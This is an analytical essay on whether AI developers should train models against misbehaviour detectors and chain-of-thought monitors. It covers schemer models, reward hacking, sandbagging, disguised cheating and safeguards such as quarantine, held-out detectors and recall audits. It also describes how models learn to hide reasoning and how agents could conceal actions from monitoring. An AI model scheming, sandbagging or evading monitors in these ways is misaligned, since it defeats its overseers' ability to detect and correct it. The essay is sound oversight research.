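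Restarting is expensive because only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, describes a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion on each run and will discard only a few models before it gives up on the method. Restarting also works well only if the test is good and a reasonable share of models are aligned. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, restarting raises the aligned share to 2%.

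The calculation also treats the runs as independent, which the reply calls very unrealistic. The same people usually think of all the ideas, and successive runs may differ only in a few settings. In an extreme case, either every idea on the list works or none does, with a 10% chance that they all work. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. The chance falls to 10% if the first model to pass is the second one, and to 1.2% if it is the third. If a developer keeps restarting in this situation, the model that eventually passes will probably be misaligned.

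The reply also shows that training on the test can sometimes be the better choice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Training on the test usually makes it less useful, but might raise the share of models that are aligned. If the test became useless but the aligned share rose from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with MacDermott's 50%. This might happen if early training on the test shaped the model's values before it was capable enough to fake the answers. MacDermott's conclusion therefore doesn't hold in every case, but this argument isn't evidence that training on a real detector would raise the aligned share this much.

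### How much information a choice carries

The theory of reused test sets offers a way to measure the pressure from choosing between models. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) start from the fact that if $k$ bits can describe everything an analyst has learned from a test set, the analyst can have received at most $2^k$ different messages. If an error has probability $\beta$ for any one fixed message, its overall probability is at most $2^k \beta$.

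The same reasoning applies to a developer who uses a detector to choose one of $N$ checkpoints. The choice carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits about the detector, so picking one of 1,024 checkpoints carries at most 10. If each checkpoint has a probability $p$ of misbehaving in a way the detector misses, and the detector played no part in producing them, then

$$P(\text{the chosen checkpoint evades the detector}) \le Np$$

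If $p$ is one in a million, the probability is at most about one in a thousand. But if $p$ is 1%, $Np$ is greater than 1, so the bound doesn't limit the probability. Ten bits are too few to find a very rare kind of evasion, but more than enough to find a fairly common one.

A reward on every episode can carry far more information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning for language models typically gives a single reward, often just success or failure, at the end of an attempt that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a summary of research by Thinking Machines, describes this reward as providing a roughly constant number of bits per episode, regardless of the episode's length. If a detector's yes-or-no verdict is part of the reward in a million episodes, it can therefore contribute up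 to a million bits.

The actual figure would be lower because predictable verdicts carry less information. If the detector flags 1% of episodes, the average information in a verdict is

$$-0.01 \log_2 0.01 - 0.99 \log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

A million episodes would still carry about 80,000 bits, or 8,000 times as much as the choice between 1,024 checkpoints. *sft v rl* (2025) points out that rewards for individual tokens could carry much more. These figures are upper limits, and most of the information may have nothing to do with evading the detector. Reinforcement learning can also build up a disguise over many small updates, whereas choosing between checkpoints can only select a disguise that one of them already has.

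Restarting carries very little information. If a share $q$ of runs passes, any kind of model can be at most $1/q$ times as common among the accepted models as among all models. In MacDermott's example, $q$ is 18%, so the limit is 5.6 times, or about 2.5 bits.

Even a few bits of selection can do serious harm if a developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest flag rate. Suppose that 19 of 20 checkpoints are honest, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of their outputs. The other checkpoint misbehaves, but its outputs look clean enough that the detector flags only 0.5% of them. All 20 pass a threshold of 2%, so a developer who picks at random from those that pass has a 5% chance of choosing the bad one. If the flag rates are measured precisely, a developer who picks the lowest will always choose it, even though a choice among 20 checkpoints carries only 4.3 bits. Picking at random from the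 checkpoints that pass a fixed threshold is therefore safer than picking the one with the lowest flag rate.

### What happens when the choices add up

MacDermott acknowledges that researchers rarely choose new runs at random. They look at earlier scores, change the recipe in a promising direction and test again. If they choose among eight recipes in each of ten rounds, they use up to 30 bits of information, enough to identify one of about a billion possible sequences of choices.

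Such choices can make a test set badly misleading. Suppose a researcher produces 10,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and reverses every answer in the sets that score below 50%. Each set now appears slightly better than chance. A majority vote on each question will score about 79% on this test, because the small accidental advantages add up, while the best single set would score only about 52%. On new questions, the majority vote would score 50%.

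Dwork and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting what the researcher learns from each test. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average result on the training set with its average on the test set. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. If they differ, the algorithm returns a value with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added. Researchers who rarely overfit can then run a very large number of tests before the test set becomes unreliable.

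Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar method for machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers repeatedly and see their scores. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With $n$ test cases and $k$ submissions, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

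$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whereas the error under the usual system can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Increasing the number of submissions from a thousand to a million would multiply $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32, but the Ladder's bound by only 1.26.

AI developers could apply the same idea by telling the engineers who design training recipes only whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best. But these guarantees only protect against lucky scores on a particular set of test cases, which fresh cases would expose, and not against mistakes that the detector makes consistently. If the detector can't recognise programs that hard-code the expected answers, a recipe that encourages hard-coding will score well however many new cases the developers collect. The limit of $\log_2 N$ bits also covers consistent mistakes, but only by restricting how strongly the developers can select for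 them.

### Aligned models and two kinds of schemer

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets out a simple model of what happens when developers eliminate the misbehaviour they can detect. A scheming model pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding this from them. The post divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers (which the monitor can detect at least some of the time) and strong schemers (which it can't detect).

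Let $a$, $w$ and $s$ be the probabilities of these three outcomes. In the post's example, $a = 0.3$, $w = 0.6$ and $s = 0.1$. If training against the monitor removes every weak schemer and has no other effect on the proportions, the remaining probabilities are

$$P(\text{aligned}) = \frac{a}{a+s} = \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 75\%, \qquad P(\text{strong schemer}) = \frac{s}{a+s} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 25\%$$

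The chance of an aligned model has risen from 30% to 75%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer has also risen, from 10% to 25%.

Training might do better than this if its lessons generalise. Let $R$ be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The ratio was $a/s$ before training and is $Ra/s$ afterwards, and there are no weak schemers left, so

$$P(\text{strong schemer after training}) = \frac{s}{s + Ra}$$

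This is no higher than the original $s$ only if $s + Ra \ge 1$. Since $a + w + s = 1$, that condition becomes

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{w}{a}$$

With the example's numbers, $R$ must be at least $1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3$.

| Value of $R$ | Aligned | Strong schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training favours concealment) | 60% | 40% |
| 1 (no generalisation) | 75% | 25% |
| 3 (break-even) | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 94.7% | 5.3% |

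A threshold of 3 is demanding because it means that every model that would have been a weak schemer becomes aligned instead. If 80% of them became aligned and the other 20% became strong schemers, $R$ would be only about 1.2 and the chance of a strong schemer would be 22%. To get below 10%, training would also have to align some of the schemers that the monitor can't detect.

The post concludes that developers should be more cautious about training when the monitor fires on many different checkpoints, even though more examples should make it easier to teach the model what to avoid. Detections across many checkpoints mean that $w$ is high. If independent runs keep producing schemers, some of those runs will probably end in strong schemers once training penalises the detectable kind. Many examples from a single checkpoint are less worrying.

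### Restarts in the same model

Restarting whenever the monitor fires gives the same result as training with $R = 1$, as a comment on the post points out. Each run has a 40% chance of passing, and the developer accepts the first that does. The chance of ending up with a strong schemer is therefore

$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.6^2 \times 0.1 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.6} = 25\%$$

Restarting until a model passes takes 2.5 runs on average. The passing model has a 25% chance of being a strong schemer whether it came from the first run or a later one, so restarting doesn't make passing models any worse, which is consistent with MacDermott's advice. It does raise the absolute risk, because the developer always ends up with a model that passes, whereas a developer who abandoned the project after a failed run would deploy a strong schemer only 10% of the time. Leaving aside the cost of the extra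 runs, training against the monitor is worse than restarting if $R$ is below 1 and better if $R$ is above 1.

The equivalence holds only if the runs are independent and the monitor catches every weak schemer. If the monitor missed 10% of the weak schemers, 46% of runs would pass. Of the accepted models, 65% would be aligned, 13% would be weak schemers and 22% would be strong ones. If the runs shared a cause of scheming, each failed run would lower the chance that the next passing model was aligned, as in the earlier example.

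The threshold of 3 is uncertain too, because nobody can observe $a$ and $s$ separately. A developer could estimate $w$ by running the monitor on several discarded release candidates, but would have to assume how the rest divide between aligned models and strong schemers. The post assumes that strong scheming is less than 10% likely at the models' level of ability. If 10% were actually aligned and 30% were strong schemers, $R$ would have to be at least 7. The post suggests estimating $R$ by training against some monitors and testing with others, but says the result might not hold in unmeasured situations.

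The rule also counts only strong schemers as a risk, although a weak schemer can do harm before anyone stops it. Suppose a weak schemer under monitoring does a fraction $h$ of the harm a strong schemer does. The expected harm is $0.1 + 0.6h$ without training and 0.25 with training at $R = 1$, so training reduces the expected harm if $h$ is above 0.25. The post makes a similar point when it says that developers who are about to hand control to an AI system may want to remove as many weak schemers as they can. It also says they might accept better-hidden scheming if other safeguards would contain it.

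On the other hand, keeping a weak schemer can be useful. Researchers could use it to show regulators or colleagues that the danger is real. They could also study how often models scheme detectably and use this to estimate how often they scheme undetectably, if the two rates are correlated.

### The case for training on caught examples

The case for training is strongest when the misbehaviour is frequent and each instance does little harm. One commenter gives sandbagging as an example and argues that developers gain little from seeing the same failure repeatedly. Training away sandbagging would also let them rely on the model for safety research, where deliberately poor work could do a lot of harm.

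Leaving such failures in the model can be a serious problem even if a filter blocks most of them. Suppose a model cuts corners on 200,000 of its 10 million tasks, and the filter blocks 160,000 of these and misses 40,000. After the developers train on the caught cases, the filter blocks only 8,000 bad results but misses 60,000, because some of the misbehaviour has become harder to detect. There are now 152,000 fewer blocked tasks and 20,000 more undetected failures. The training was worthwhile if an undetected failure is less than 7.6 times as bad as a blocked task, which may well be true of careless summaries but would not be true of stolen credentials.

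Supporters also point out that developers already train models on imperfect signs of good behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the debate, notes that the usual methods reward outputs that look good to a human or AI judge, and that the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest. It quotes Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason why training on a model's behaviour should be acceptable and training on its internal activity forbidden. He thinks the answer depends on evidence that researchers don't yet have. A detector that reads activations might even help teach a model to do the right thing for the right reason, since its outputs alone may not reveal its reasons.

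Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers could study how to remove misalignment by repeatedly testing against their detectors, or even by training against them. It adds that more robust detectors would make this more useful.

### Regularisation and honest models

Zhou and Tao took their set-up from broader experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026). *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* reports that training against a detector in those experiments produced honest models when the regularisation and the penalty were both strong enough, and that the quality of the detector also mattered.

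A standard result in reinforcement learning helps to explain why both have to be strong. Suppose the training objective subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy for a given request is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y) - \lambda D(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training therefore multiplies the starting frequency of each kind of output by a factor that depends on its total reward. A large $\beta$ brings these factors closer together, so a kind of cheating the starting model rarely uses tends to stay rare even if it earns a high reward.

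In the earlier coding example, disguised cheating earned more on average than honesty whether the penalty $\lambda$ was 1 or 5. The next table applies the formula to that example, assuming that every attempt earns the average for its kind and that the starting model produces 100 open cheats and one disguised cheat for every 1,000 honest attempts.

| $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Open cheats per 1,000 honest attempts | Disguised cheats per 1,000 honest attempts |
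|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 100 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 163,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 52 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.03 | 3.3 |

With weak regularisation, disguised cheating eventually displaces all other behaviour. Strong regularisation limits it but also weakens the effect of the penalty, so open cheating remains common until the developers raise the penalty. With a better detector that caught 20% of disguised cheats, a penalty of 5 would make honesty earn more reward than either kind of cheating.

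Strong regularisation slows the learning of useful skills as well as disguises, and it works only if disguise is rare to begin with. If the starting model produced 100 disguised cheats for every 1,000 honest attempts, the last row of the table would have 332 disguised cheats. A model that can already leave things out of its reasoning, such as GPT-6 Astra, might be a much worse candidate for it than the older open models in these experiments.

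### Filtering with gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, found a different way to train on a detector's findings. Their detector, GRIFT, examines how the model's weights would have to change to make a given chain of thought more probable. The researchers attach small LoRA add-ons to five layers of the model and calculate the gradient

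$$\tilde g(x, y) = \nabla_\phi \left[-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\phi$ stands for the add-ons' weights. They compress this long list of numbers into a shorter one, called a fingerprint, and sort the fingerprints into two clusters. A language model standing in for an expert then reads the 16 examples nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the cheats. GRIFT scores every other response by its distance from the two centres.

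The researchers tested GRIFT on mathematics and programming problems that contained disguised hints, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a model could answer by guessing. In the mathematics problems, the hint was the correct answer, presented as a problem number. A response counted as honest if it stayed correct when the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one. GRIFT's F1 score was about 80% on the programming and logic tasks. TRACE, a detector that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can answer, scored about 60%. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10% on programming and 40% on logic.

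To reduce cheating, Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before the model came to rely mainly on shortcuts. They collected new responses from that checkpoint, discarded those with wrong answers and those that GRIFT flagged as cheating, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives the results on the real task.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
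| No shortcuts in the data | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Shortcuts, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

GRIFT gave the best result of any intervention on all three tasks. But in mathematics, going back to an earlier checkpoint accounted for 24.8 of the 31.4 percentage points gained over no intervention, and GRIFT's selection of examples added 5.1 points more than a random selection did. In programming, fine-tuning on a random selection made the model worse, so the choice of examples mattered much more.

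These results are more convincing than a low detector score because the researchers measured accuracy on the real task. GRIFT also selected the examples only once, so the model couldn't keep adjusting to it. The experiment is still a long way from training against scheming. The mathematics and programming results come from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and rely on loopholes the researchers planted. About 12% of the mathematics examples that GRIFT kept failed the test with the wrong hint, so the model was still learning from some cheats. GRIFT also became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were cheats, so developers have to act early.

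### Whether developers could tell that training worked

Opponents of training on caught cases argue that it destroys the evidence developers need to judge the result. One critic of the three-type model accepts that training could work in theory but advises against it in practice, because developers would need other trusted detectors whose errors were unrelated to those of the detector they had trained against. The critic doubts that such detectors exist.

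If training teaches a model to satisfy a detector, developers lose most of the evidence that a clean result would have given them. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that training removed the misbehaviour and a 50% chance that the model now hides it. If the detector passes 99% of models that no longer misbehave and 10% of models that hide their misbehaviour, then by Bayes' rule a clean result raises the chance that the misbehaviour is gone to 91%. If the detector passes 98% of the models that hide their misbehaviour after such training, a clean result leaves the chance at about 50%. Zhou and Tao showed that the danger is real, as their models cheated heavily despite a median score of zero.

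The same critic adds that companies have reasons to claim success whether or not they have achieved it. A clean-looking chain of thought helps a company release its model, and outsiders will find it much harder to prove a problem if the most obvious evidence is gone.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to find out how it produced that output. The survey of the debate quotes John Wentworth, who objects even to training on outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Wentworth's position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods that make current models usable. Mowshowitz's rule is easier to follow, although it doesn't prevent spillover from rewards on outputs.

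Training only on minor failures doesn't fully answer these objections. In the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, models that had learned to hide their use of leaked information also hid it on tasks they had never trained on. So if developers penalise a model for discussing small shortcuts, it might also stop admitting to more serious misbehaviour. This is less of a concern when the detector reads the work itself, such as an edited test file, and the developers can check in another way whether the work has improved.

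### When reliance on monitoring declines

The case for training against a monitor may change over time. *Should you train against the monitor?* argues that it depends on how much of a system's safety comes from monitoring and how much from the model's alignment. If people have already handed important decisions to AI systems and monitoring no longer protects them, they lose nothing by training against the monitor. The post suggests that developers slowly begin such training as AI development enters its most critical period, because alignment will probably matter more then. For now, it gives about a 35% chance that a company with only one model to deploy should train it against the monitor.

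The recent decline in monitorability gives this view some support, because developers lose less by spoiling a monitor that already misses a lot. But training against a weak monitor also achieves less, since the monitor catches fewer examples to train on and leaves the model more ways to evade it. Lower monitorability also doesn't make models better aligned. Developers need evidence of alignment before they can safely rely on it, and much of that evidence currently comes from the monitors they would be training against.

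## Keeping the two uses apart and checking that it works

A developer that wants to continue relying on a monitor has to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. The accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that intending to do this isn't enough. The most useful safeguards are therefore ones that a program can enforce or an inspector can check.

### What developers have promised

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues as a call for more research on monitorability and for developers to try to keep chains of thought monitorable. That September, OpenAI said it was advocating transparent chains of thought across the industry. After releasing most of its test data in April 2026, it promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models and added results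 for four earlier ones. These steps can't all be credited to the Korbak paper, since OpenAI had advised against strong pressure on the chain of thought months before the paper appeared. OpenAI's promise applies only while monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy, so it could stop publishing results just as monitoring begins to fail.

OpenAI's rules for its own training have become more specific. In April, Guan and colleagues wrote that the company aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought. This wording allows weak or indirect pressure, and outsiders can't check an aim. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that automated graders do not see the chain of thought, a rule that an inspector could test. The October post on OpenAI's monitoring system has a section on avoiding incentives for obfuscation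 or evasion. The company leaves a flagged sample's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training.

These rules mainly concern rewards, so a company could follow all of them and still fine-tune its next model on conversations that a filter had selected.

Anthropic's equivalent practice is not to train on the chain of thought, with the two exceptions described earlier. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon reports what happened when a small training run put pressure on the reasoning. That evidence is useful, but it is not a promise to avoid the effect.

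### Keeping the reasoning away from the reward

The most direct safeguard is to remove the chain of thought before a transcript reaches the grader. The program that assembles the grader's input passes on only the task, the final answer and perhaps the record of actions. The grader can't penalise reasoning it doesn't see, even if someone carelessly instructs it to judge the model's intentions. This would have prevented the accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't stop spillover, and it works poorly if the model repeats its private reasoning in its answer.

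Removing chains of thought from graders' inputs can fail, so developers also need to scan those inputs. OpenAI used an automatic scanner to discover that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought. A developer could make such a scan more reliable by adding a random string to the stored copy of each chain of thought and searching every grader's input for it. The model never sees the string, so it can't learn anything from it.

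Scanning every episode matters most for rare faults, which a person reading a small random sample would probably never see. But the scan would miss reasoning that another model summarised before it reached the grader, because the summary would probably leave the string out.

### Tracking flagged records

Deployment records need a different safeguard because the detector has already affected them before anyone considers them for training. A label on each record could list the detectors that scored it, their verdicts, and whether a filter replaced the reply. Anything made from the record, such as a summary or a rewritten answer, would carry the same label.

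Labels on the training examples alone can't reveal a conversation that somebody dropped. An inspector has to compare the training set with the pool it came from. If a fraction $p$ of the pool was flagged, and $k$ of the $n$ training examples were flagged, then

$$z = \frac{k - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

gives the difference from a random selection in standard deviations. Suppose the detector flagged 1% of the pool, and the training set has 20,000 examples. A random selection would contain about 200 flagged examples. If there are only 120, $z$ is about −5.7, which chance can't plausibly explain. The comparison works even if nobody used the flags deliberately and the selection came from user ratings that blocks had lowered. It can't identify the cause, however, since engineers might have removed the same conversations for unrelated reasons.

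Developers could also quarantine flagged records in storage that training programs can't read. This would prevent engineers from using the records as negative examples or rewriting them until they pass the detector. But quarantining only the flagged records has the same effect as dropping them, as in the earlier example of two rounds of filtering.

To avoid this, the developer has to keep the unflagged replies from the same traffic out of training, as well as the flagged ones. It could still train on the users' requests, paired with new replies from a source that the detector didn't help choose. The filter might slightly influence even the requests, because users reword them after a refusal, but this influence is much weaker than that of training on the filtered replies.

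### Separating people and recording decisions

A developer can deny the team that designs rewards and training data access to the detector's verdicts on individual examples, since that team is the most likely to optimise against them. The team that runs the detector would have no power to change the training. This separation makes it harder for an engineer to build a reward around what the detector tends to flag or miss, whether deliberately or through many small adjustments.

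Complete separation isn't practical, because a training team has to know when its model is attacking another company's servers during a run. The team usually doesn't need a list of every sentence that raised the monitor's score, though.

A held-out detector gives an independent check on the result. Developers keep it out of both training and the choice between models, and run it only when a model is otherwise ready for release. If it finds much more misbehaviour than the detectors used during development, that is evidence of obfuscation. It should use a different kind of evidence from those detectors, because a model that evades one detector tends to evade similar ones. Descriptions of it should also stay out of the training text. This makes it hard to decide whether to publish the test, because publication lets outsiders repeat the measurement but may also put the test into later models'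 training text.

Each decision based on a held-out detector makes the detector a little less independent, just as reusing a test set makes it less reliable. A decision log tracks this loss by recording, for every decision, who saw which scores, what the options were, and which one they chose. Calculating how much information about the detector the choices could have carried requires a record of the rejected options.

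OpenAI evidently keeps something similar. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of the company's outside assessors will have access to its intervention records. A log would also fit into the structured safety documentation that OpenAI thinks should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

| Safeguard | Leakage it prevents or reveals | Main gap | Status |
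|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding reasoning from graders | Direct grading of reasoning | Spillover | Stated rule at OpenAI |
| Scanning grader inputs | Accidental exposure | Paraphrased reasoning | OpenAI has used it on past runs |
| Labels on data | Selection by verdict | Can't identify the cause | Proposal |
| Quarantine | Negative examples and rewrites | Selection, if only flagged records go in | Proposal |
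| Separate access rights | Rewards built around the detector | Emergencies require exceptions | Proposal |
| Held-out detector | Obfuscation, from any cause | Wears out with use | Proposal |
| Decision log | Repeated choices between models | Depends on honest entries | OpenAI keeps intervention records |

The safeguards marked as proposals follow from the ways that leakage happens. Companies may already use some of them without having said so.

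### Checking for a decline in monitorability

Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning itself can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Keeping a monitor out of training therefore can't preserve everything that makes it useful, and developers have to keep measuring monitorability even if every safeguard works.

These measurements can themselves produce false alarms. In OpenAI's test for sandbagging, the monitorability score appeared to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run, which could have been a sign of obfuscation. Guan and colleagues traced this to how they had chosen which problems to count.

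The test samples a model's answers to each problem 30 times with an intervention meant to cause sandbagging and 30 times without it. The estimated effect is

$$\widehat{TE} = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the shares of samples that show the behaviour with and without the intervention. The researchers had counted every problem with a positive estimate. But if an intervention has no effect, about half of the estimates still come out positive by chance. The monitor was losing marks for failing to detect sandbagging that had never happened.

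The corrected method randomly splits each set of 30 samples into 18 and 12. A problem counts only if its effect in the 18 is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the monitor is then scored on the 12. Using the same samples for both steps would favour problems where luck had exaggerated the effect. The apparent decline was noise. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of problems qualified, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

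### Estimating recall after deployment

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic assess their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Human reviewers examine only the real activity that the monitors flag. Synthetic attacks are useful because the developer knows which transcripts contain harmful actions, but they measure recall only on misbehaviour that somebody thought to construct.

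Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, and they don't always behave better in tests. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", meaning reasoning about what a test checks for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

To estimate recall on real misbehaviour, developers have to review a random sample of the outputs that the detector passed. Let $C$ be the number of confirmed cases among the flagged outputs, $s$ the share of unflagged outputs that they review, and $m$ the number of misses they find there. Each miss in the sample stands for $1/s$ misses in total, so the estimated recall is

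$$\hat r = \frac{C}{C + m/s}$$

Suppose reviewers confirm 400 cases among the flagged outputs and find 5 more in a random 5% sample of the unflagged outputs. This implies about 100 misses in total and a recall of about 400/500, or 80%.

Because five is a small count, another sample of the same size could easily contain two or nine misses. The usual 95% interval for a count of five is about 1.6 to 11.7, which corresponds to 32 to 234 misses in total. Recall could therefore be roughly 63% to 93%. The table shows how this range depends on the sample.

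| Unflagged outputs reviewed | Misses found | Estimated recall | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 80% | 63% to 93% |
| 20% | 20 | 80% | 72% to 87% |
| 5% | 0 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

Reviewing four times as many outputs roughly halves the range. The last row shows that recall could be 84% even when the sample contains no misses.

These ranges assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction $q$ of the misses in the sample, the estimated total becomes $m/(qs)$. If $q$ is one half, the five cases imply 200 misses, and recall falls to 67%. A larger sample doesn't correct this error.

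Reviewers can also mistake harmless outputs for misbehaviour. If the detector passed a million outputs, a 5% sample contains 50,000. A reviewer who was wrong about one harmless output in 10,000 would report about five misses even if the sample contained none. A second reviewer can easily correct these mistakes, because there are only a handful of reported misses to check.

Finding what the reviewer overlooked is harder. Developers can mix known cases of misbehaviour into the sample and use the share the reviewer catches as an estimate of $q$, though real misbehaviour may be better hidden than the planted cases. They can also give the reviewer more evidence than the detector had, such as network logs or the results of extra tests. The reviewer could also question the model, since OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind its answers improved monitorability.

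OpenAI runs a version of this audit, in which a language model reviews a random 5% of the traffic that the activation probes don't flag. The audit can't reveal misbehaviour that the language model also misses.

The audit records need the same protection as the detector's verdicts. They contain the misses the developer most wants to correct, so it is tempting to train on them. If the developer penalises the next model for what the reviewer found, that model may learn to evade the reviewer too, and later audits would overestimate the detector's recall.

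### What outsiders can check

Outsiders without access to a company's systems can read what it publishes and test the models it sells. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a public record in September 2026, with six reports on behaviour from the preceding six months. These reports describe cases OpenAI noticed, so they can't show how many it missed.

Outsiders can also run OpenAI's published monitorability tests, but the results depend on how much of a model's reasoning they can see. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to GPT-5's reasoning increased monitors' catch rate for side tasks by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be partly because METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. It may also be because monitors caught Claude very often even without its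 reasoning. Separating these explanations would require the original text of Claude's reasoning.

Checking whether a detector's verdicts have leaked into the training signal requires access to the training pipeline. The review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research shows that companies can give outsiders this kind of access. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the two reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' prompts, and interviewed about a dozen staff. The reviewers' 61-page internal report focused mainly on how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring, rather than on leakage into training.

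The public learned much less than OpenAI did from METR and Redwood's review of the company's monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

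In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for longer reviews. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Apollo Research's part is the closest to a test for leakage. It will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, checkpoints, intervention records and flagged behaviours. It could use this access to compare flag rates in the training set and the pool, and to trace which decisions depended on a detector.

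The terms are better than those of the earlier review. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish findings from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes them independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. An assessor who sees only selected data could miss leakage, because the selection may leave out the data that a detector helped to choose.

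monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that embedded evaluators also test whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor might share the faults of the agent it watches. An inspector could find every verdict safely separated from training and still have no reason to believe the verdicts.

Schulz describes a way to test how hard it is for a model to evade a monitor. Researchers first explain the monitor to the model, then suggest strategies, give it private space to plan, search automatically for better strategies, and finally train it against the monitor. With enough of this training, the model evades the monitor completely, so the developer has to argue that the model's real training applied less pressure than that. Schulz says that how to compare the test with real training rigorously is an open problem, and even full access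 doesn't solve it. A decision log and a scan of the reward code would help set an upper limit on some of the pressure, but they can't measure spillover.

### What separation costs

When misbehaviour is rare, most flags are false alarms, so quarantine discards mostly good data. The loss may be concentrated in subjects such as network security, where the next model may need the examples most. The developer loses far more data if it also quarantines unflagged replies to avoid using the detector to select training data.

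Known faults also take longer to correct, and the deployed model keeps them in the meantime. A developer that refuses to train on a flagged case has to find the cause of the fault and repair the training environment, or build a separate test of the fault and look for a training method that improves the model's result on it. OpenAI already turns some of its auditors' findings into fixed tests and uses those tests to compare remedies.

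At two minutes per output, a person would also need almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to review the sample of 50,000 and find five misses. A language model can do most of this at much lower cost, but people still have to check how often it is right. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment during training, slow its releases. A competitor that skips such work can release models sooner, and customers may not notice the difference until a monitor misses something serious.
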